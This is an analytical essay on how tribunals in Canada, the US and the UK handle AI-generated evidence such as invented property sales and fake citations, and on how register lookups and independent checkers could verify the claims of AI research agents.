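The Property Assessment Review Panel's August 2025 code of conduct requires everyone in a panel hearing to disclose whether they used AI "to generate or support evidence". This applies to BC Assessment's staff as well as to owners and their agents.

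The code requires disclosure but has no rule against inaccurate evidence, so an owner who discloses that ChatGPT found the sales has complied even if one of them is invented. Participants may disclose orally, so the assessor might first hear about the chatbot during a 30-minute hearing, too late to look up the sales. The code also doesn't define AI. A chatbot's list of sales clearly counts, but it is less clear whether an owner must disclose the AI summary above a page of search results, or whether the agency must disclose a statistical valuation model.

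A panel can warn someone who breaks the code. If that isn't enough, it can adjourn, continue in writing, exclude the person, or end the hearing and decide on the evidence it already has.

The Property Assessment Appeal Board, the next stage up, has a stricter code. As Lambie reported from the *Ren* decision, the code forbids inaccurate, misleading or manipulated submissions, and requires parties to disclose any reliance on AI and correct errors once they know of them. An invented sale would break the ban on inaccurate submissions whether a chatbot or the owner made it up.

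Parties may also fail to follow disclosure rules. Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court has required a declaration at the top of any document with AI-generated content. Its chief justice said in Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure* that the court "unfortunately" hadn't received many. Low AI use could partly explain this, but the court was worried enough to post explanatory videos.

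How much disclosure helps a board depends on how many chatbot users disclose. Suppose, hypothetically, that a board receives 1,000 appeals. Chatbots helped to write 300 of them, and 30 of those contain an invented sale. Seven of the other 700 also contain one. If every chatbot user discloses, the board can find 30 of the 37 bad appeals by checking only 300. If one in five discloses, the board will find about 6 by checking the 60 disclosed appeals, or fewer if the people who disclose are also more likely to have checked their work.

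### Naming someone who checked

The Ontario Land Tribunal's *Practice Direction on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Tribunal Proceedings* requires any document with AI-generated content to open with a declaration that a named individual has "reviewed and verified" all of that content and the authenticity of every authority cited. The rule applies to hearings that start on or after March 30, 2026. The declaration therefore covers an AI-generated table of sales as well as any cited rulings.

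The tribunal will not rely on inaccurate AI-generated material and may strike it from the record. A false or missing declaration can lead to a costs order. But the tribunal promises that a declaration won't, in itself, count against the person who makes it.

An invented sale could still go undetected under the direction. It sends people to CanLII to check case law but doesn't name a register for checking facts, so someone could "verify" a sale by asking the chatbot about it again. It also exempts documents where AI only suggested changes to a person's own draft. An owner who listed five sales and then swapped one for a chatbot's suggestion might reasonably think they didn't need to make a declaration.

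The Ontario Land Tribunal mostly hears planning disputes. Ontario's assessment appeals go to a board within Tribunals Ontario, and Macintosh Zheng classifies Tribunals Ontario's AI policy as a warning. A homeowner who appeals an assessment using a chatbot's list of sales therefore faces a much weaker rule than a developer in a planning dispute.

California has a rule similar to a certification requirement, but it covers only legal citations and statements of law. In *SABPLINC, dba Ananda Bhaven* (Wilson, 2026), a restaurant company appealed a sales tax bill of $85,251 and cited several opinions of the state's Office of Tax Appeals that did not exist. The hearing officer refused to address the arguments based on them. The *SABPLINC* opinion forbids false citations, false statements of law, and any citation that the person responsible for the filing has not "personally read and verified", whether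 or not it came from AI.

The office had not dealt with hallucinated citations before, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *California Tax Tribunal Mulls AI Rules as Fake Citations Surface* (2026). The office published the opinion as precedential in July 2026, so parties in later appeals can rely on it. But the opinion doesn't bind the county boards, such as San Francisco's, that hear property assessment appeals in California.

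An appeals board at the US Department of Labor goes further than California. In its model statement, the filer confirms that the "materials and cases" generated with AI are not fictitious. The board threatens sanctions, up to dismissal of the appeal, for fabricated material, whether written by a person or an AI system.

### Banning fabricated evidence

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides matters such as small claims and condominium disputes, has the most direct rule on factual evidence. Its *CRT Standard Rules effective February 1, 2026* (2026) prohibit parties from submitting false or fabricated evidence, including evidence "created or altered by an artificial intelligence tool". A separate rule forbids citing nonexistent cases and legislation.

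The wording allows two readings. The rule could ban false evidence, with AI as one way to produce it, or it could ban anything an AI tool created, even if every word is true. Macintosh Zheng describes the rule in the second, broader way, but the tribunal's explanations support the narrower reading. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Can I use AI tools in evidence and arguments?* tells people not to submit "fake evidence" and gives AI-created evidence as an example. The tribunal's *New CRT Rules Effective February 1, 2026* (2026) justifies the rule by the delay that fake material causes. The narrower reading also makes more sense, because the broader one would exclude an accurate table of recorded sales just because a chatbot generated it.

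The table applies each rule to two lists of sales that a chatbot wrote, one with an invented sale and one with only real sales.

| Rule | List with an invented sale | List in which every sale is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British Columbia review panels | Complies if the owner discloses AI use | Complies if the owner discloses AI use |
| British Columbia appeal board | Breach, even with disclosure | Complies if the owner discloses AI use |
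| Ontario Land Tribunal | Tribunal won't rely on the false material; possible costs | Complies if a named person verified it |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal | Breach | Complies on the narrow reading |
| California Office of Tax Appeals | Outside the citation rule; the burden of proof still applies | Outside the citation rule; the burden of proof still applies |

Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted court rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and it expected to have the text ready in November (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*). A UK report on AI-prepared court documents includes recommendations on people without lawyers and on expert evidence (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*).

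### Caution in the US federal courts

The US Tax Court, which hears federal tax disputes, has been slower to make rules. Over three-quarters of its cases involve self-represented parties. In Bloomberg Government's *Tax Court Navigates AI Misuse Rules for Self-Represented Filers* (2026), Judge Mark Holmes said the court wants to "proceed gingerly" because people who aren't lawyers don't violate professional ethics by citing a fake case. He had seen hallucinated cases fewer than a dozen times and had not sanctioned anyone for them.

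The court can impose penalties of up to $25,000 for frivolous arguments or for delay. But Gilbert Rothenberg, a former Justice Department tax official, pointed out that someone can use AI badly to support a good argument, which that penalty may not cover. He expected the court to let self-represented taxpayers redo their arguments instead. Holmes raised the idea of making filers certify that they had not used AI, but doubted it would make sense because AI has legitimate uses.

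Proposed Rule 707, a rule of evidence for the federal courts, has stalled. It would apply to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness. Evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human would have to meet the standard for expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods, according to the draft that Law360 published.

The committee in charge voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The draft received more than 70 written comments. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis.

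In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, which put it at least three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary. By November, officials were slowly moving toward shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

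Rule 707 would probably have done little about invented sales. It would have covered machine output that resembles expert testimony, such as a chatbot's opinion that a house is worth $480,000, but a chatbot's claim that 118 Maple Street sold for $380,000 is a statement of fact. The rule would also have bound only federal courts, and property appeals start before local and state boards, many of which don't follow formal rules of evidence.

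The law professor Jeffrey Bellin sees a narrower gap. In an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), he says he thinks the existing rules mostly work, but that none squarely stops a non-expert witness from testifying about ChatGPT's conclusions. An owner who tells a board that, according to ChatGPT, the assessment is too high does much the same thing.

### Does it matter who wrote a true list?

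Macintosh Zheng has proposed in his Slaw column that, by default, AI-generated material should carry no weight as evidence until the party offering it shows where it came from and why the tribunal should trust it. Tribunals sometimes reach that result already. The Civil Resolution Tribunal disregarded one party's material from ChatGPT and Claude, and Quebec's labour tribunal dismissed a worker's AI-generated research on the cause of a shoulder injury. A written default would save adjudicators from working out the approach afresh in each case and tell parties in advance what to bring.

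Suppose two owners cite Sale A from the earlier example, which closed at $500,000. One copied it from the county's website and the other from a chatbot. If the deed and the transfer declaration confirm the date and price, the sale is equally good evidence for both owners. A board that gave it less weight because it came from a chatbot would make less use of good information about the market.

The proposal works well here if the owner can answer "where did it come from?" by producing the register entry. It would work badly if a tribunal wanted to see the chatbot's history instead, because that history can't show that a house sold for $500,000, though it might show how the owner got the list.

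AI use matters more for the parts of an appeal that no register can confirm. A chatbot may have described a house as run-down, added $15,000 for a garage, or picked the five cheapest sales out of 20. The owner's prompt might show that they asked only for low prices. But an agent working for the owner has the same incentive to choose low prices, so a rule for everybody would be better. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's rule that parties must hand over all the relevant evidence they have, even if it hurts their case, would help. An owner who had all 20 sales would have to produce the other 15.

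Macintosh Zheng admits that his default would not stop a determined person from passing off AI-generated material as their own. It works when a party discloses AI use or an opponent objects. This discourages disclosure, because an owner who admits to using a chatbot has to prove more than one who keeps quiet. In *Ren*, the panel's chair could not tell whether AI had produced the false rulings.

The easiest fix is to drop the words "AI-generated" and give no weight to any sale cited without a source. A tribunal took a similar approach to ordinary business records in the California restaurant's appeal. The company had logged $968,695 of sales as exempt from tax but had no receipts or other source documents to support them. The tax agency allowed $151,454 of that as an estimate and taxed the rest. The Office of Tax Appeals upheld this regardless of who had typed the logs, and added that without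 documents the agency need not have allowed even the estimate.

### Owners who can't afford an appraiser

An appraisal typically costs several hundred dollars, which may be more than a successful appeal saves in a year. A chatbot is the only help some owners can afford, and if they must disclose that they used one, they may expect the board to dismiss what they say. The threat of a costs order makes this worse, because few people would risk an award like the $910 in *Ren* to save a few hundred dollars in tax, even if their assessment was too high. Nobody seems to have measured how many owners these rules deter, but cautious people with good cases might well give up before reckless ones do.

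False material wastes the other side's time and the tribunal's, as Bridal complained in *Ren*. Other owners also have to wait longer for a hearing. The Civil Resolution Tribunal warns that a party who submits fake material may have to pay the other side's legal expenses and compensate them for their time.

This is a good argument for penalising falsehoods, particularly when someone refuses to correct them, but it doesn't justify discouraging the use of AI. An owner whose chatbot listed five real sales hasn't wasted anyone's time. The Ontario Land Tribunal separates the two fairly well. It promises not to hold a declaration of AI use against anyone, but it can still award costs for misleading material.

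Macintosh Zheng recommends that every tribunal make that promise and give people a clear way to correct their own errors. He also wants guidance on how to check. Canada's Social Security Tribunal, for instance, tells parties to search legal databases for a case and warns that if they can't find it, it may not exist. An assessment board could give the same advice about sales and link to the register.

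Any penalties should apply to governments at least as strictly as to taxpayers. An Internal Revenue Service motion in the Tax Court case *Khoja v. Commissioner* cited a nonexistent case, and the judge held a hearing in March 2026 to ask the lawyer who signed the motion about AI use and safeguards. An assessor's office has staff and a file of local sales, so it has much less excuse than a homeowner for citing a sale that never took place.

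### A register extract for every sale

A board could require both sides to provide a parcel number and a register extract for every comparable sale, instead of asking who wrote the list of sales. The extract would be a copy of the official entry showing the date and, where the register includes it, the price. Anchorage's appeal form already asks for the parcel number, so the extract would be the main addition there.

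An owner who got a list of sales from a chatbot would look up each one, and would find no entry to print for a sale the chatbot had invented. If the chatbot had altered a price, the printout would not match the owner's table, and a board member could see this without doing a search. Most owners would catch these errors and remove the sale before filing, so nobody would need to accuse them of anything.

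At three minutes a sale, five extracts would take about 15 minutes, roughly as long as Jim Wang spent on his whole appeal. Some land title offices charge for copies, so a board should also accept printouts from a free official search, such as BC Assessment's. British Columbia's panels would need to count the extracts as one document, or five sales would use half of an owner's ten-document limit. Owners who struggle with online searches could ask the assessor for the entries.

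The penalty for a missing extract could be mild. The board would disregard the sale unless the owner had other proof, such as a closing statement, and would draw no conclusion about the owner's honesty. This would protect people who cite a real sale that isn't in the register yet.

An extract wouldn't expose an unsuitable sale, a mistake about a house's condition or a one-sided selection, so the assessor would still have to raise those points. But the assessor could spend the hearing on them instead of working out which house the owner meant.

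Someone could also use AI to forge an extract. Federal rulemakers have drafted a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), that would require the opponent to first produce enough evidence to support a finding that an item is fake. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Evidence Rules Agenda Book*, 2026). For a property sale, the opponent could produce that evidence by looking up the document number.

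Spot checks would catch some forgeries without much work. If one of five extracts is forged, a reviewer who looks up one at random has a 20% chance of finding it, and one who looks up two has a 40% chance. If all five are forged, the first lookup will expose the fraud.

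## What happens in appeals where no public register exists?

Unlike the sale price of a house, the cause of a worker's shoulder injury isn't recorded in a public register. In disputes like the worker's, tribunals ask for original documents, witnesses or qualified experts. Several Canadian tribunals have given no weight to a chatbot's answer when a party offered nothing else.

### Which facts can a record settle?

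Anyone can usually consult official records of land, companies and court rulings. Normally, only the person concerned and the institutions involved can see medical, tax, benefit and immigration files. There may be no record at all of an animal's condition on a particular day, the cause of an injury or what someone said on the telephone.

A single dispute can involve facts of all these kinds, so the table sorts facts rather than disputes.

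| Fact | Best record | Who can see it | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A house sold for $500,000 | Deed and transfer declaration | Anyone, where prices are public | Whether the house was in good repair |
| A veterinarian has a licence | Professional register | Anyone | Whether the veterinarian examined the animal |
| A worker has a torn tendon | Medical file | The worker, the doctor and the agency deciding the claim | Whether the job caused the tear |
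| A company reported $90,000 of sales | Tax return | The company and the tax authority | Whether the figure is true |
| An asylum seeker described an attack | Interview transcript | The asylum seeker and the government | Whether the attack happened |
| A horse needed dental work last March | Often none | Nobody | Everything, unless someone examined the horse |

The opposing party also tends to hold the restricted records. A tax authority holds the returns of the taxpayer it is in dispute with, and a clinic accused of negligence wrote the patient's chart. Such records can still be used to catch facts a chatbot invented, but they aren't neutral in the way a land register is.

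### Three Canadian decisions from 2026

In *Lee v. AutoCanada MR Motors*, a contract claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Lee represented himself and relied on information from ChatGPT and Claude and on posts from internet forums. The tribunal bans fabricated evidence. In reasons quoted by Sookman (2026) in *Here is a speech I prepared for the JusticeNet Advisory Board Meeting*, the tribunal noted that earlier decisions had refused to rely on AI-generated evidence because of "its inherent unreliability". It could accept second-hand statements, but it gave Lee's evidence no weight because nobody had identified the authors or their qualifications.

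In *Iida v. Meadow Lane Equine Clinic*, a negligence claim, Iida used ChatGPT to list common signs that a horse needs its teeth floated (the sharp edges filed down), summarise the findings of a Dr. Wise, and review the clinic's records. The clinic objected that this evidence was unreliable. The tribunal agreed and gave it no weight.

The tribunal could have checked the list of signs against a veterinary textbook and the summary against the findings themselves. In the passage that Sookman quotes, it doesn't identify any mistake in ChatGPT's output. It didn't need to find one, because it can read the records for itself, so a summary adds little even if it is accurate and is misleading if it isn't. This seems a better reason for rejecting the summary than inherent unreliability, because it will still hold if chatbots become more accurate.

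In another case about an animal's care, the Civil Resolution Tribunal relied directly on a clinic's chart notes, which recorded that staff had told the new owners to bring the animal in and that the owners had said it was too far to travel. The notes therefore provided some evidence even of a conversation. The tribunal decided whether the clinic had been negligent by applying the standard of a competent veterinarian, which a chart or a summary of it cannot supply.

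The third decision, *Côté et Placements JF Desgagné*, came from Quebec's labour tribunal. A worker submitted a large amount of AI-generated research to prove that his job had caused his shoulder injury. The tribunal dismissed all of it, as Macintosh Zheng briefly reported in Slaw. He didn't say whether the research cited real studies.

Even real studies cited by a chatbot can hurt a claim. Harrison (2026), an advocate for injured workers in British Columbia, describes a man who asked a chatbot whether his work had caused the arthritis in his back. The chatbot said yes and cited scientific articles, which he sent to WorkSafeBC, the province's workers' compensation agency. The articles supported a much weaker link than the law requires, and the agency used them against him when it denied the claim.

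Suppose 100 in 10,000 people develop this kind of arthritis, compared with 130 in 10,000 people who do a certain job. Even if the job causes the whole difference, it accounts for only 30 of the 130 cases, or 23%. A study with that result would show a real link, but most of the workers with arthritis would probably have developed it anyway. Searching a medical database would confirm that the study exists but would not reveal this problem.

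### Invented facts in animal, asylum and injury cases

In *Lee* and *Iida*, the problem was mainly that nobody could vouch for the material. In *LaPointe v. Chief Animal Welfare Inspector* (2025), a case before Ontario's Animal Care Review Board, the veterinarians whose opinions were filed may not have existed. Joshua LaPointe was contesting the removal of 34 dogs, and his filings included a document titled "veterinary opinions supporting the case". The inspector's lawyer pointed out that the veterinarians were not on the provincial college's register and argued that the opinions were probably fabricated.

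LaPointe admitted using ChatGPT to do research and structure his arguments, and said he hadn't meant to deceive anyone. The adjudicator, Anxhela Peco, did not decide whether the opinions were fabricated or came from veterinarians elsewhere. Slaw's *Generative AI and Self-Represented Litigants in Canada* (2025) attributes the phrase "likely fabricated" to her, but in the decision it appears in her summary of the inspector's argument.

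According to Peco, the ordinary rules on experts could deal with the opinions. A party must disclose an expert's name, contact details and qualifications, along with a signed acknowledgement of the expert's duty to the tribunal. Any signed report must set out the expert's instructions, the conclusions and the basis for them. A chatbot can make up all of these details, but the other side can try to telephone the expert.

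Peco refused to dismiss LaPointe's appeals. In the two about a dog named Patch, she excluded much of his material because he had ignored orders on how to file it. He had sent more than 200 emails, some with attachments several hundred pages long. He could still testify and use two books of documents and photographs that the inspector's side had helped him compile.

Governments can also rely on invented facts. In 2026 a British judge examined a decision to refuse asylum to a Moroccan woman who described forced child marriage, rape and years of domestic abuse. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had relied on a note about conditions in Morocco that appears never to have existed. The judge suggested that AI might have invented it, according to The Law Platform's *UK Judge Questions Home Office's Alleged AI Use After Fake Evidence Cited*.

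The Home Office publishes its country notes, so its staff could easily have checked whether this one existed. A reviewer who caught the invented note would still have had to decide whether the police in Morocco would protect this particular woman, which would have been much harder to check.

Harrison describes an injured worker who believed his doctor had missed some injuries. He gave a chatbot his claim records and asked for a first-person account of how the accident had caused those injuries. The chatbot made up symptoms and misrepresented medical findings, and he nearly filed the result as his own statement. Someone checking his medical file could have caught the misrepresented findings. A symptom such as pain is harder to disprove, because people don't tell their doctors about every ache. Harrison names neither the worker nor the case, so this is weaker evidence than a published decision.

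A chatbot can also write a useful account if the person supplies the facts. The War Horse describes Chip, a US Marine Corps veteran of the Vietnam War, who entered his symptoms of cancer and post-traumatic stress disorder into a chatbot. The chatbot wrote a disability claim, which he proofread several times against what he knew before submitting it. About six weeks later the government gave him a 100% disability rating, which raised his monthly payment by $2,000. He might have won with his own wording, so his success doesn't show that the chatbot helped.

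### When only one side can see the record

Since April 2026, the Home Office has used an AI tool to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Claimants can correct the interview record but can't see the summary (Illingworth, 2026, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*). The Home Office checked 203 summaries, and 45 (22%) failed. A summary may fail for reasons other than an invented fact, so 22% isn't the rate at which the tool invents facts.

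*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, found that Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the government doesn't tell claimants about the tool. Comparing a summary with the transcript would expose many of the mistakes. The claimant is probably the person best able to spot them, and could do so if sent both documents.

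In tax appeals, the tax authority often has documents it could use to check a taxpayer's story. Omar Rafique appealed to a UK tribunal against personal liability for his company's value added tax penalties. His emails, which the tribunal found were AI-generated, cited false legal authorities and blamed a third party. One email still contained the placeholder "[Name of Agent/Third Party]", so the chatbot may have supplied the claim about a third party as well as the false authorities.

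The tribunal ordered Rafique to produce 18 items, including the tax returns and the third party's identity, according to Ross Martin, a tax information service. After Rafique had a heart attack, the tribunal gave him two more months and asked for a medical certificate on headed paper. He missed the deadline, and the tribunal later refused to revive the appeal.

### What tribunals ask for instead

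A decision on a US veteran's disability claim, published by the Department of Veterans Affairs, sets out three steps for assessing evidence. The board asks whether the source is competent on the matter, then whether the evidence is believable, and finally how much it proves when weighed with the other evidence. A veteran is generally a competent source on his own pain but not on its medical cause. Under this approach, a chatbot's opinion about the cause would fail at the first step. If a chatbot wrote the veteran's account of his pain, the board would still have to decide whether it believed the veteran.

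Original documents are a better source than chatbots for some questions. A 2025 Slaw column describes an airline passenger who asked ChatGPT whether he would have made a connecting flight. The Civil Resolution Tribunal gave the answer no weight. The airline's arrival and boarding times would have been more useful. In another case, a party used ChatGPT to try to prove that two emails came from the same device. The emails' technical data might have provided some evidence.

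In *AA v SOSHD* (2026), the barrister Matthew Lee discusses a UK immigration case about how much weight to give a witness's letter that ChatGPT had translated. A human translator can check such a translation against the original letter, but finding out whether the letter is true usually requires questioning the witness.

Tribunals can also reject second-hand accounts when no AI is involved. British Columbia's public car insurer held a driver, Abdul Aziz, half responsible for a sideswipe and billed him $3,647.10. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the insurer's second-hand account of the crash, according to Insurance Business' *ICBC loses 50/50 liability call after tribunal rejects insurer's hearsay evidence*.

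In a dispute over plumbing work, the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected ChatGPT's opinion because the tribunal's rules require expert evidence to come from a person. In *Alguire v. DBM Automotive Ltd* (2025), it accepted a named, neutral mechanic as an expert on a vehicle that broke down two days after its owner collected it from a repair shop. The owner was claiming $5,000, and the fee for hiring an expert could use up a good part of a claim that size.

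A tribunal can give a chatbot's answer no weight. This takes little effort and doesn't require the tribunal to accuse anyone of lying, but it has to know that a chatbot wrote the answer. An appeal panel for injured workers in British Columbia, which Sookman quotes, said that experienced decision makers can identify AI-generated submissions relatively easily. That may be too confident, because decision makers wouldn't know about the submissions they missed.

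Writing style is also a poor guide to whether a statement is true. Harrison describes a worker who had AI polish an email in a dispute that depended on his credibility. The email lacked the typing errors and exclamation marks of his earlier messages, and the official gave it less weight, though the polishing may not have changed any facts.

A signed statement about what someone checked would be fairer. In *Elden*, a UK tax case from January 2026, a tribunal found that an accountancy firm's document contained inaccurate AI-generated summaries of rulings. For the next version, it required a signed statement, either from the taxpayer that he had checked the information or from each contributor specifying which details they had checked. *AI at the tax tribunal* (Cattell, 2026) reports that the tribunal also warned that uncorrected errors lead it to treat the rest of an AI-assisted document with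 great caution. *Elden* concerned legal authorities, but the same statement could cover a taxpayer's account of the facts.

### Is there a "CanLII for facts"?

Macintosh Zheng wrote in Slaw that "there is no CanLII for facts." That is true of the cause of Côté's injury and the state of Iida's horse, but some other facts can be checked against published sources. Ontario's register of veterinarians gave the inspector's lawyer a reason to doubt LaPointe's experts, and the Home Office could have looked for the Moroccan note in its own publications.

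CanLII can confirm that a ruling exists and provide its text, but someone still has to read it and decide whether it supports the argument. Similarly, where prices are public, a sales register can confirm what a house sold for, but not the $15,000 adjustment for a garage in the earlier example. To support that adjustment, an owner needs an appraiser or a set of comparable sales, much as Iida needed a veterinarian.

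## What would the same checks require of AI research agents?

A research agent is an AI system that searches for sources, reads them and writes a report over many steps with little supervision. If it cites house sales, the checks from property appeals apply almost unchanged. The agent should attach a register entry to each sale, a separate program should look up the entry again, and the report should leave out any sale that neither the agent nor the program can find.

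If an agent invents 5% of the sales it cites, a report citing 20 sales has a 64% chance of containing at least one invented sale. A check that catches 90% of invented sales would cut that chance to about 10%, but only if the checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the agent. The check also wouldn't catch a real sale that is a poor comparison.

### What the agent should record

For each sale, the agent would save the register's identifier (such as a deed number), a copy of the entry, the time of the search and a status.

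| Status | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed | The register matches the draft | Both give a price of $500,000 |
| Contradicted | The register has the sale but a detail differs | The draft has $504,000 and the register $540,000 |
| Not found | The register should cover the sale, but a search finds no entry | The parcel has no deed from around the cited date |
| Not checkable | No register that the agent can search covers the fact | "The kitchen was renovated in 2024" |

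Each detail needs its own verification status. In a state that keeps sale prices secret, marking the whole sale "confirmed" would wrongly suggest that a public record supports the price too.

The time of the search matters because registers change. A county may not have recorded last week's deed yet, and an assessor may correct a floor area next month. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an AI research assistant that handles a similar problem by labelling each file current, stale or unverified. It also keeps the log of the agent's actions outside the agent's control. A similar separation would be sensible for sales, with ordinary software setting the status from the search result, because a model can make up a confirmation just as it can make up a price.

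A record that an agent can't find may still exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, looked up 904 titles in an academic database and found no match for 239. It called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches also failed and the reference contained details that could be shown to be false. An agent that can't find a property sale usually can't telephone the land title office to check, so it should leave the sale out and tell the user why.

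Adjustments belong in a separate list, because no register contains them. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a research agent that stores each claim with its evidence and marks whether the claim is exploratory. The agent's files also include a program that regenerates the reported numbers without AI. With a program like that, a tribunal could change the garage adjustment from $15,000 to $10,000 and immediately see how the median changes.

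An agent that can't search the register should say so and not supply any sales. It can still help, for example by explaining how to request the assessor's list of comparables, as Jim Wang did in Maryland.

### A trial on five sales

The whole procedure is short enough to write out.

```
if the agent cannot search the register:
    tell the user, cite no sales, and stop

for each sale in the draft:
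    search the register afresh, using only the cited address and date
    save the identifier, a copy of the entry, and the time

    if there is no entry:
        mark the sale "not found" and leave it out
        go to the next sale

    for each detail (date, price, floor area):
        if the register does not cover it: mark it "not checkable"
        if it matches:  mark it "confirmed"
        if it differs:  mark it "contradicted", show both versions,
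                        and calculate with the register's

    if the sale came after the valuation date, was between relatives,
    or has a price that is not checkable:
        ask a person whether to keep it

list each adjustment separately, with the reason for it
list the similar nearby sales that the draft left out
recalculate the median
```

The home in the earlier example is assessed at $520,000. An agent's draft cites Sales A and C correctly but gives Sale B's price as $504,000 instead of $540,000. It also adds Sale D, an invented sale at $480,000, and Sale E, a real sale from a father to his daughter at $450,000. Sales D and E need no adjustment.

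| Step | What it changes | Adjusted prices left | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | Nothing yet | $450,000, $480,000, $489,000, $515,000, $520,200 | $489,000 |
| Search for each entry | Removes D, which has no entry | $450,000, $489,000, $515,000, $520,200 | $502,000 |
| Compare the details | Corrects B's price | $450,000, $515,000, $520,200, $525,000 | $517,600 |
| Ask a person | Removes E as a family sale | $515,000, $520,200, $525,000 | $520,200 |

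The draft supported a $31,000 cut in the assessment, but the checked list supports no cut. The first two checks account for most of that change, and software can do them without help.

Sale E is harder to check. If the parties reported their relationship on the disclosure form, software can flag the sale, but a person still has to decide whether to keep it, because IAAO allows some family sales. If they left that part of the form blank, Sale E would match the register in every detail and stay in the list. Only someone who knew the family or the neighbourhood, or who wondered about the low price, would catch it.

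The procedure searches again because a checker that reads the writer's notes can repeat the writer's mistakes. If the agent had already copied the wrong price, $504,000, into its notes, a checker with only those notes would confirm it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness in existing research agents. The reviewing agent often works from the same evidence as the writing agent, so it checks that the draft is consistent and misses errors from earlier steps.

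### How many inventions would get through?

If an agent has a 5% chance of inventing each record, a report with 20 records contains one invented record on average. The chance that it contains at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

If 5% of records are invented, a check that catches 90% of inventions leaves a 0.5% chance that any given record is an undetected invention. The chance of at least one in 20 records is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%. A second check that caught 90% of the remainder would reduce it to about 1%.

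These figures assume that errors are independent, but they could be correlated in a fairly harmless way. Suppose the checker catches every invention in nine reports out of ten and none in the tenth, perhaps because the register's website was down. It still catches 90% overall, and the chance that a given report has an uncaught invention falls to 6.4%, though the affected reports keep all their inventions.

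Inventions are more likely to get through if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose a model caught 90% of the errors people had planted in a test. It then checks a draft by another copy of itself and accepts 40% of the inventions because it shares the writer's mistakes. It catches 90% of the rest, which is only 54% of the total. The chance that at least one invention gets through is now 37%, almost four times the original estimate. The 40% is illustrative, but there is good evidence that models share errors.

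### Would a different model be a better checker?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random from three wrong options. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so using better models won't necessarily prevent shared mistakes. When one model marked another's answers, it tended to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself, especially if both came from the same company.

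Adding more checkers helps less when their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. At that correlation, ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21)). By the same formula, a hundred judges would provide only about as much as 4.6 independent ones.

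Changing the type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a model specialised for grading, and the language models also made nearly all of the specialised model's confident errors.

Still, using a checker from another company seems better than using the same model twice. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the outside model may just have been a better reviewer. A cheap outside model was no better than the original. Even the mixed pair missed over 40% of the errors, so a 90% catch rate would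 be optimistic for this kind of review.

AI models don't always favor judgments made by models from the same company. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI systems that write up medical appointments, used models from two companies to judge whether possible errors were real. When they disagreed, a third model broke the tie. It came from the same company as one of the judges but agreed with the other in 531 of 812 cases.

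The research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard the group expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which reports an earlier round, found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than at tasks that involve judgement. This is a reason to leave a checking model as little to judge as possible.

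Checking a sale price takes very little judgement. Once software has the right register entry, it can compare $504,000 with $540,000 without using a model. This also avoids a problem that *Pramana* (2026) describes, in which testing an AI judge requires another reliable judge, which then needs testing too. People can test a sale-price checker against the register instead. A model may still have to read the draft and choose the right entry, so shared errors could occur at those steps, but there are far fewer opportunities for them.

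### How well do automatic checkers work?

Of the things researchers already check automatically, academic references are the most similar to house sales. *CheckIfExist* (2026) presents a free tool that searches for a reference in three databases and responds within seconds. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that retrieves the published details and shows which differ from the reference, much like the comparison step above.

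*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five such tools on documents with hallucinated references. The tools often gave useful warnings, but they sometimes extracted references incorrectly or produced inconsistent results, and the databases had gaps. Sales should be easier to match by parcel number than papers are by title, but nobody seems to have run a similar test on land registers.

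Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports on 130 research questions, with links to web sources. Software extracted each cited sentence and fetched the page, and an AI judge decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the sentence. For the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

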